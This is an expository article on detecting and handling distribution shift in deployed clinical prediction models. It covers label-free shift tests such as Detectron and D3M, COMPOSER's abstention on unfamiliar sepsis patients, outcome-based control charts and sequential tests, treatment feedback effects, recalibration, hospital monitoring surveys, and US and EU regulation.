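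*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents a test called the Detectron. It trains new classifiers to do well on the old data and, as far as that allows, to contradict the deployed model on the new data. With ten new patients, for example, each disagreement earns a reward of 1/11, so contradicting the model on all ten is worth less than classifying one more old patient correctly.

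Each further classifier focuses on the new patients for whom the earlier classifiers' predictions matched the model's. The disagreement rate is the share of new patients for whom at least one classifier's prediction differs from the model's. The test repeats the procedure with unseen patients from the old population and reports a harmful shift if the disagreement rate is clearly higher for the new patients. Ginsberg and colleagues found that the test could work with as few as ten new cases. According to them, the method that did best in Rabanser and colleagues' comparison needed about 200.

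The Detectron has to train new classifiers for every batch of patients, and the hospital has to keep the original training data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a method called D3M that avoids both. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each patient instead of a single one. The average over that range gives the model's actual prediction. Random draws from it act like slightly different models.
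2. **Calibrate.** D3M takes a random batch of m old patients who were not in the training data and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for them. For each set, it records the share of patients whose prediction differs from the model's own, and it keeps the largest share, called the maximum disagreement rate. Doing this for 1,000 batches gives a reference distribution.
3. **Deploy.** D3M calculates the maximum disagreement rate for a batch of m new patients. It raises an alarm if this is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the reference distribution, where α is the false alarm rate the hospital will accept.

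In symbols, with ȳᵢ as the model's prediction for patient i and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ as the prediction in the k-th alternative set,

φ = max over k of (1/m) · (number of patients with ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ)

Suppose α is 5%, each batch has 200 patients, and 950 of the 1,000 reference values are below 9%. A new batch triggers an alarm if some alternative set contradicts the model on at least 18 of the 200 patients. Even when nothing has changed, about one batch in 20 will trigger an alarm by chance, so a hospital that tested one batch a week would get two or three false alarms a year.

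### How D3M did on hospital data

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days, using data from more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. They looked at one harmless shift and one harmful one, with batches of 200 patients and an α of 5%.

The harmless shift was the passage of time. The model was trained on patients from before 2018 and applied to each half-year from 2018 to the end of 2021. Its performance hardly fell, even though this period included the pandemic. D3M kept a low false alarm rate and compared well with the other methods.

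For the harmful shift, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added increasing numbers of patients over 85. The model's performance clearly fell, and every method tested detected the shift. D3M's true alarm rate was competitive with the best, but this was an easy test. In the older group 7.8% of patients died, compared with 0.8% of the younger group, and checking the patients' ages would have been enough to reveal the shift.

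Two public datasets give a better idea of how many patients D3M needs. In one, a heart disease model moves from Cleveland and Hungary to Switzerland and a veterans' hospital in California. In the other, a model that detects cancer in images of lymph node tissue moves to a new hospital. Both models perform worse after the move, so a good monitor should raise an alarm. The table gives the share of trials in which each method raised one.

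| New cases | Heart disease: D3M | Heart disease: Detectron | Lymph nodes: D3M | Lymph nodes: Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 24% | 89% | 97% |
| 20 | 25% | 57% | 93% | 100% |
| 50 | 69% | 82% | 99% | 96% |
| 100 | 93% | – | 100% | – |
| 200 | 99% | – | 100% | – |

D3M almost never missed the shift with 200 cases. It was unreliable with 50 or fewer heart patients, and its results varied a lot between training runs.

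These figures probably overstate how well D3M would work in practice, because Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well it detected the shifts being tested. A hospital could not do that for a shift that hasn't happened yet. The figures also include only runs in which D3M gave false alarms on less than 10% of batches from the old population, but a hospital could apply the same filter, since it requires only old data.

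D3M can also fail in theory. If the alternative models already disagree with the deployed one as much on old patients as on new ones, the chance of a true alarm falls to roughly the false alarm rate, however many patients the hospital tests. This is more likely when the original model is poor, which is also when people most need the method to work.

### Withholding a score from an unfamiliar patient

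A batch test can show that a hospital's patients have changed, but not whether to trust an individual patient's score. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, checks each patient before giving a score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works.

COMPOSER converts a patient's vital signs, lab results and other data into a vector, much as face recognition software does with a photo. It compares this vector with two stored sets of past examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. The comparison uses cosine similarity, and a patient who resembles few of the stored examples gets a high "nonconformity" value. For each set, COMPOSER then calculates

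p = share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient

COMPOSER compares each new patient with a set of septic examples and a set of non-septic ones. If 5% or less of each set is at least as unusual as the patient, COMPOSER marks the case as indeterminate and gives no score. A patient with figures of 3% for the septic set and 4% for the other would get no score. If the second figure were 20%, the patient would get one, because resembling either group is enough.

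The researchers trained and tested COMPOSER on 515,720 hospital encounters at San Diego and at Emory in Atlanta.

| | Intensive care | Emergency departments |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| PPV | 24% to 38% | 13% to 21% |
| Hourly checks marked indeterminate, patients without sepsis | 25% to 28% | 14% to 16% |
| Hourly checks marked indeterminate, patients with sepsis | 12% to 14% | 7% to 10% |

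COMPOSER withheld scores about twice as often from patients without sepsis as from patients with it, which is preferable. Typically, only about 1% of septic patients had no usable score throughout the hours when an alert would have counted as correct.

The effect of the refusals on false alarms is less clear. Shashikumar and colleagues report that in Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER produced 85% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than a simpler neural network, yet they give nearly the same PPV for both models, 24% and 23%. Two models that catch the same share of sepsis cases and have the same PPV should produce about the same number of false alarms, so these figures are hard to reconcile. COMPOSER also handles missing and outdated measurements differently from the simpler model, which may account for some of the improvement.

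Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat a patient with an indeterminate result differently from one with a low score. They suggest ordering more lab tests when the result is indeterminate because of missing data. They also propose tracking the share of indeterminate results each week or month, since a rise would be a sign of distribution shift.

A patient can closely resemble past cases and still have a score in the range where sepsis is hard to confirm or rule out. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, a follow-up from May 2025, describes a system that keeps COMPOSER's check for unfamiliar cases. It sends cases with scores in the uncertain range to a language model, which assesses 19 possible conditions, including heart failure and influenza.

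Withholding a prediction is easier in a hospital than on the road. Doctors look for sepsis even when a model gives no score, but a car that doesn't recognise what is in front of it still has to brake, steer or carry on, and stopping in a fast lane can be dangerous.

### Whether COMPOSER saved lives

COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. Nurses received its alerts and decided whether to call a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it.

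After the launch, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends, adjusted for the season and how ill patients were, predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alerts, a difference of 22 deaths. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately, which is a plausible way the alerts could have helped.

The evidence is weaker than the reported 1.9-point reduction makes it seem. The death rate among septic patients fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% before the launch to 9.5%. The other 1.1 points come from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The 95% interval for that prediction was 9.8% to 13.0%, so the observed rate was only just below it. The study did not assign patients at random, and both departments used the alerts, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Deaths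 fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The study also left out patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics because of a false alarm.

Even if the whole improvement was real, it came from a package that included staff training, months of preparation and a new alert. To test the effect of refusing to score some patients, researchers would have to compare COMPOSER with a version that scores everyone.

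### Harmless alarms and invisible shifts

Many shifts that a monitor can detect don't make a model less accurate. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) wanted a sepsis task in which a shift did reduce accuracy. They first tried splitting the records of more than 60,000 intensive care patients by hospital, but well-tuned models trained on patients from one of the two hospitals were no less accurate on patients from the other.

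Splitting by length of stay did produce a drop. Models trained on a patient's first 47 hours in intensive care were about six percentage points less accurate on later hours. A monitor that watched for differences between hospitals could therefore have raised a false alarm, while the harmful change was happening to patients who simply stayed longer in the same beds. (Accuracy is a crude measure for a rare condition, so equal accuracy at the two hospitals doesn't guarantee equal calibration.)

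Across their 15 tasks, Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy tended to drop more when the base rate changed more. This is a problem for monitoring without outcomes, because the base rate can't be observed directly without them.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, an October 2026 study of chest X-ray models, separates three questions that alarms tend to combine: whether the data changed, whether the change affects information the model uses, and whether it worsens a given performance measure. X-ray images can change in ways that don't affect the information the model uses. Stable scores don't prove that a model is safe, because it may be failing a subgroup or losing calibration. In the mental-health simulation, the model's positive predictive value fell from 78% to below 70%, and none of the monitors that ran without outcome data gave a reliable signal.

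Pure concept shift is impossible to detect from inputs alone. When a court starts texting reminders of hearings, defendants miss fewer of them but have the same ages, charges and records as before, so they get the same scores. Every method described here would be comparing two identical populations:

P(alarm after the reform) = P(alarm before the reform) = α

If the link between inputs and outcomes changes but defendants look the same as before, testing more defendants or using a better test would not reveal the change before outcomes are known. Refusing to score unfamiliar cases, as COMPOSER does, would not help either, because each defendant looks familiar. D3M's guarantees explicitly assume that the link has not changed.

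Ginsberg and colleagues go further, claiming that covariate shift is the only kind anyone can identify without outcomes. This is slightly too strong, since label shift usually changes the mix of inputs too, which a monitor can detect. But the monitor can't distinguish label shift from covariate shift without further assumptions.

In practice, concept shift often comes with a visible change. When COVID-19 reached American hospitals, the share of patients flagged by Epic's model more than doubled, and any of these monitors that tracked the scores would probably have raised an alarm. But hospitals would still have had to find out which flagged patients had sepsis to know whether the extra alerts were correct.

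## Monitoring with outcomes and correcting the model

Once a hospital knows which patients developed sepsis, it can compare them with the model's predictions and detect even pure concept shift. The simplest check divides the observed number of cases in a period by the expected number, which is the sum of all the patients' predicted risks:

O/E = observed cases / sum of predicted risks

A ratio above 1 means the predictions were too low on average. If sicker patients arrive and the model scores them correctly, both numbers rise and the ratio stays at 1, so a harmless change in the mix of patients does not trigger an alarm.

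Errors in different groups can cancel out, so the hospital also needs a ratio for each group. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit of a model used at Stanford for advance care planning, which settles in advance what treatment a seriously ill patient would want. Clinicians gave 99 of 225 patients a positive label, 1.5 times as many as the model predicted. Among patients over 90, the ratio was 2.5. The audit was inconclusive for many other groups because fewer than 10 patients were available for the calculation.

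### How many patients it takes to notice a change

Suppose a model gives patients a 5% risk of sepsis, and their true risk rises to 8%. Among 383 patients, a hospital would expect 19 cases at the old risk and 31 at the new one. If it raises an alarm at 27 or more, it will do so by mistake about 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and it will detect the real increase nearly 80% of the time. The number of patients comes from

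n = ((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / (0.08 − 0.05))² ≈ 383

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. A group that makes up a tenth of patients needs 383 patients of its own, so the hospital has to score ten times as many people.

| Whose risk has risen from 5% to 8% | What the hospital tracks | Patients it must score | Time at 400 patients a month |
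|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Overall rate | 383 | 1 month |
| A tenth of patients | That group's rate | 3,830 | 10 months |
| A tenth of patients | Overall rate | About 33,000 | 7 years |

Detection takes so long in the last row because the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.3%. Tracking every group separately would produce more false alarms, as testing many inputs does.

### Control charts

Hospitals usually want to monitor results as they come in rather than wait for 383 patients and test once. Factories have long used control charts for this, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends them for medical models. A Shewhart chart evaluates each period separately and conventionally raises an alarm when the result is three standard deviations from the expected value. With 100 patients a week and an expected risk of 5%, an alarm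 would require 12 cases in one week, which is unlikely even after the risk has risen to 8%.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at detecting small, lasting changes because it adds up the excess from week to week:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Oₜ − Eₜ − k)

Here k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the increase the hospital wants to detect. For an increase from 5 to 8 cases a week, k is 1.5. In this made-up example, the risk rises in week 4 and the hospital sets the alarm at a total of 8.

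| Week | Cases (5 expected) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 (alarm) |

Feng and colleagues simulated a model that predicts blood pressure, and their chart raised an alarm only five patients after the link between inputs and outcome changed. An alarm would probably take longer at a hospital tracking sepsis, because the simulated change was fairly large and a blood pressure reading carries more information than a yes-or-no outcome.

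They suggest a faster substitute for outcomes that are slow to arrive. A hospital with a model of 30-day survival could track how well the model predicts survival to day 5. The substitute can be fairly crude, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary statistical test has a 5% false alarm rate only if someone runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. A hospital that tests each month's new patients separately has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). If it retests all its data so far each month, false alarms build up more slowly, but one will eventually happen. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the error rate of an ordinary 10% bound stayed within 10% when they checked it once, but soon exceeded 10% when they recalculated the bound as data came in. Dividing the 10% among all the planned tests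 fixed this but made real changes harder to detect.

A betting game shows how a test can stay valid however often anyone looks at it. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the sepsis risk has risen from 5% to 8%. Each patient who develops sepsis multiplies the money by 0.08/0.05, or 1.6, and each patient who doesn't multiplies it by 0.92/0.95, or about 0.968. If the risk is still 5%, the average multiplier is

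0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1

so the game is fair. In a fair game the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, no matter how long the gambler plays. The hospital can therefore update the total after every patient and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the risk really is 8%, the alarm takes about 400 patients on average, close to the 383 for a single planned test.

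This simple version requires the hospital to name both risks in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas use more flexible bounds that don't, as long as the measure of error has a maximum value. Their method raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + ε

Lₜ is a lower bound on the model's average error since launch that holds at all times simultaneously. U is an upper bound on the error in the developer's test data, and ε is the increase the hospital will tolerate. Suppose a model was wrong in 10% of 1,000 test cases. In one of the paper's simulations, the margin for uncertainty with 1,000 cases was about 2.5 percentage points, which would make U 12.5%. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm would sound only once Lₜ passed 17.5%. An increase to 12% would almost never trigger it, as intended. But an increase to 17% would usually go unnoticed too, even though it exceeds the tolerance, because the developer's test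 was too small to estimate the original error rate precisely.

One experiment tested a network that reads handwritten digits on images distorted in several ways. Moving the digit within the frame was the only distortion that consistently caused an alarm, although it looks the least serious to a person.

Lₜ covers the whole period since launch, so a bad month after two good years may not raise an alarm. The hospital can instead start a new test with every patient and respond to the first alarm from any of them, but the guarantee is then much weaker. If each test has a false alarm rate of δ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ patients, which is only 20 for a rate of 5%. To guarantee an average wait of at least 10,000 patients, the hospital would need a δ of 0.01%, and such strict tests take longer to detect real changes.

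### When a useful alert makes the model look wrong

All these methods assume that recorded outcomes show whether the predictions were right. That assumption fails when an alert leads doctors to treat a patient and prevent the predicted event. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. The more infections the drugs prevent, the more false alarms the model appears to have raised.

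Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and treatment prevents half of the events that would have occurred among them.

| Per 1,000 patients | If nobody acted on the alerts | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Events among the other 900 | 20 | 20 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |

The model is as good as before, but its PPV appears to have halved. When Ansari and colleagues simulated successful treatment in the records used for a real hospital model, its AUROC also fell significantly. A hospital that took such drops as evidence that the model had got worse might retrain or abandon a model that was preventing harm.

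Conversely, if a study counts sepsis only when doctors order a culture and antibiotics, as the study by Wong and colleagues did, an alert that prompts both orders can help create the case it predicted.

The cleanest remedy is to hide the score for a random sample of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues object that this amounts to a permanent randomised trial, and that it may put patients at risk once doctors rely on the score. It is also slow, because a hospital that hides the scores of one patient in ten again needs 3,830 patients to notice that a 5% risk has become 8%.

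Tracking patients' outcomes instead of the model's accuracy doesn't require withholding anything. But deaths may fail to fall even when the model is fine, because doctors distrust it or have no effective treatment. They may also fall for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the season or a change in care.

Another proposal is to add treatment as a model input. That works only if treated and untreated patients with the same other inputs would have had the same risk without treatment, which is seldom true. Sicker patients get more treatment, so the model tends to associate treatment with higher risk, much as Epic's first version did with antibiotics. It then gives higher scores to patients whose events doctors have prevented.

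Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many events the model prevented and adding them back:

true PPV = recorded PPV − CE / P(A)

P(A) is the share of patients flagged, and CE is the model's effect on the overall event rate, which is negative if the model prevents events. They calculate CE from the effect of the treatment and the share of patients who receive it before and after launch. Suppose the treatment lowers a patient's risk by 25 percentage points, and the share treated rises from 6% to 14%. CE is then −0.25 × 0.08, or −0.02. In the example above, this gives a PPV of 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40%, the correct value.

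In their simulations, a 16-percentage-point increase in treatment made the recorded sensitivity about 40% too low and the recorded PPV about 65% too low, in relative terms, while the corrected figures stayed close to the truth. The correction relied on a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, which was available in the simulations but would be the hardest thing for a hospital to get. The correction will also be wrong if doctors choose whom to treat partly for reasons missing from the records, and no test can rule that out. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't fit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

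### Tracing a drop in performance

An alarm does not show what went wrong, but the method of Zhang and colleagues can help to divide the blame. Suppose accuracy falls by 10 percentage points after both the mix of patients and the link between inputs and outcome have changed. The new mix alone would have cost 2 points and the new link alone 5, so the other 3 come from the combination. The method averages each cause's effect over both possible orders:

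- mix of patients: (2 + (10 − 5)) / 2 = 3.5 points
- link to the outcome: (5 + (10 − 2)) / 2 = 6.5 points

Reweighting the old records to resemble the new data in just one respect gives an estimate of what that change would do alone. The weights come from classifiers trained to distinguish old records from new ones. Reweighting can't represent a kind of patient who never appears in the old records, and each additional change doubles the number of combinations of changes.

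Even after a correct split, the cause still needs some investigation, because a changed link can mean that the disease has changed or only that the monitors are different, as in the fictional case from Butler and colleagues.

### Repairs in order of effort

| Response | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Move the alert threshold | Too many or too few alerts, from any shift that keeps the ranking intact | Misleading scores |
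| Correct for the new base rate | Label shift | Other kinds of shift |
| Refit the intercept and slope | Scores that are too high, too low or too extreme overall, including from simple concept shift | Poor ranking and most subgroup errors |
| Retrain | Concept shift, and covariate shift towards patients who were rare in the old data | Bad outcome labels and faulty measurements |
| Switch off | Harm from wrong alerts | Patients whom correct alerts would have helped |

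Moving the threshold takes minutes, and the base-rate correction takes one line of arithmetic. If sepsis rises from 5% to 8% of patients and septic patients look the same as before, the hospital multiplies the odds in every score by

(0.08 / 0.92) / (0.05 / 0.95) = 1.65

The correction raises a score of 5% to 8% and a score of 20% to 29%. If doctors want an alert at a true risk of 20%, they can get the same alerts without correcting the scores by lowering the threshold to 13%. The correction matters more when doctors read the score itself.

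Applying this correction whenever the base rate changes would be a mistake. If sepsis is more common because the hospital now admits older patients, a good model will already have given them higher scores, and multiplying the odds would count the same change twice. The O/E ratio shows whether the scores already reflect the change, since it stays near 1 if they do.

The next step is to fit a new line through the old scores, using recent outcomes:

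log-odds of the new score = a + b × log-odds of the old score

The intercept a raises or lowers all the scores, and the slope b spreads them out or pulls them in. With an a of 0 and a b of 0.6, a score of 90% becomes 79% and a score of 10% becomes 21%, which would suit an overfitted model whose scores are too extreme. As long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change, so this repair would not have been enough for the Chicago arrest models, where some risk factors had reversed direction. Feng and colleagues describe an intermediate option that adds a few variables likely to have shifted, such as the type of ward, to the old score. This can also correct an error in a group that someone has already identified.

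Of the possible corrections, retraining can fix the most problems but also carries the most risk. Feng and colleagues note that a complex update can fit noise, and that simple updates often work well in medicine because new data arrive slowly. A model retrained only on recent patients may lose what it learned from earlier ones, while one retrained on all patients may adapt too slowly. Retraining would not have fixed the main fault in Epic's first version if the new outcomes had still been billing codes.

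The old model's effects can also contaminate the new data. A retrained model may learn that patients with alarming vital signs usually recover, when they recovered because an alert brought a doctor. OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023) reports a simulation with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The simulation covered retraining a model after use, building a new model where another was already running, and using two models at once. It showed that using a model can change the data in ways that make models perform worse. Feng and colleagues cite a similar feedback loop in predictive policing, where retraining on recorded crime can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

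Switching a model off makes sense when its alerts do more harm than good and nobody can repair it quickly, as Michigan judged in April 2020. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a November 2026 review, advises departments to set warning and stop thresholds in advance and keep a way to return to the previous version. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford's hospitals use to decide which systems to update, modify or switch off.

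### Who checks in practice

The best-known figures on American hospitals come from a *Health Affairs* study by Paige Nong and colleagues, who analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that 79% of the hospitals using predictive models had models from the company that supplied their records software.

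These numbers may make hospitals look more careless than they are. ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology, published more detailed results from the same survey and the next one:

| Hospitals that use predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
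| Tested some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |
| Monitored some or a few after launch | not asked | 20% |

Nong's 61% and 44% are close to the 2023 figures for all or most models, so they probably exclude hospitals that tested only some. But the higher totals may be overstated, because hospitals reported them themselves and "evaluation" could mean anything from a calibration study to a brief look at a vendor's dashboard. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them locally, which is hard to reconcile with 82% of hospitals testing at least some models for accuracy. In 2024, 18% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital monitored its models after launch, far more than said it didn't.

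Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models, and also less likely to have any. The reasons Nong gives in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* include cost, a shortage of skilled staff and the lack of any incentive or clear requirement to test.

### What the law requires

US rules for medical AI concentrate on the period before a hospital starts using a model. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* lists the main ones: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to test AI-enabled medical devices for safety and efficacy before selling them, certified records software must meet transparency requirements for AI, and health care providers that receive federal money must not discriminate. Device makers also have to report deaths and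 serious injuries that their products may have caused, but a score that gradually loses calibration would rarely lead to such a report. None of these general rules sets a schedule for comparing a hospital's predictions with its outcomes. By contrast, the law requires the Justice Department to revalidate PATTERN, the federal prison score, every year.

The transparency rules could change because the US health department has proposed revising its certification programme for health software (Health IT Answers, 2026). The FDA has become more flexible about updates. In 2022, it required companies to leave an approved algorithm unchanged, which prevented bad updates but also useful ones (Feng et al., 2022). Congress has since allowed companies to get a plan for future changes approved in advance.

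The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime (Article 72). Organisations that use such a system must monitor its operation and tell the provider about risks (Article 26). As passed in 2024, the Act counts hiring tools and police assessments of reoffending risk as high-risk, along with AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. These duties were due to begin in 2026 and 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

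The delay matters less for medicine than for hiring, because the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. For hiring tools, US audit laws are a weak substitute, since New York City's law requires audits to measure selection rates but not accuracy.

### The case against heavy duties

A requirement to monitor every model would burden small hospitals most, and they might not learn much from it. A hospital that scores ten patients a week would need nine months to notice that a 5% risk had become 8%, and more than seven years to notice the same change in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of its patients. Frequent reports on every subgroup would be mostly noise.

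Vendors could do much of this work by pooling data from many hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2025 had models from their records vendor. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, wants policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. Vendors could also run stress tests before release. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) presents a way to search existing test data for the patients on whom a model would do worst if, for instance, doctors ordered a certain blood test less often.

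But pooled results can hide a problem at one hospital, and a vendor that monitors its own product has a conflict of interest. Feng and colleagues expect hospitals to make local adjustments and vendors to make larger updates, and they want an independent body to do the monitoring. This division seems sensible, though vendors would have to give outsiders access to models they have often kept confidential.

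Critics also worry that constant monitoring will lead to needless retraining. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found declining performance in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns that this figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will decline. It says that retraining should follow an investigation, not every detected shift. A law could require checks on a model without requiring changes to it, and a tolerance like the one in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method would prevent many unnecessary investigations.

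Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes a cheaper system aimed at the devices whose behaviour is hardest to predict, with longer and longer intervals between checks. Lengthening the intervals would suit a model that drifts slowly, but it could miss a sudden change like the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, asks departments to consider at least once a year whether a model needs reassessment and, in the meantime, to track the inputs most likely to drift. Even a small hospital could do something similar for a sepsis score by counting each week's alerts, which requires no outcome data and almost no staff time.
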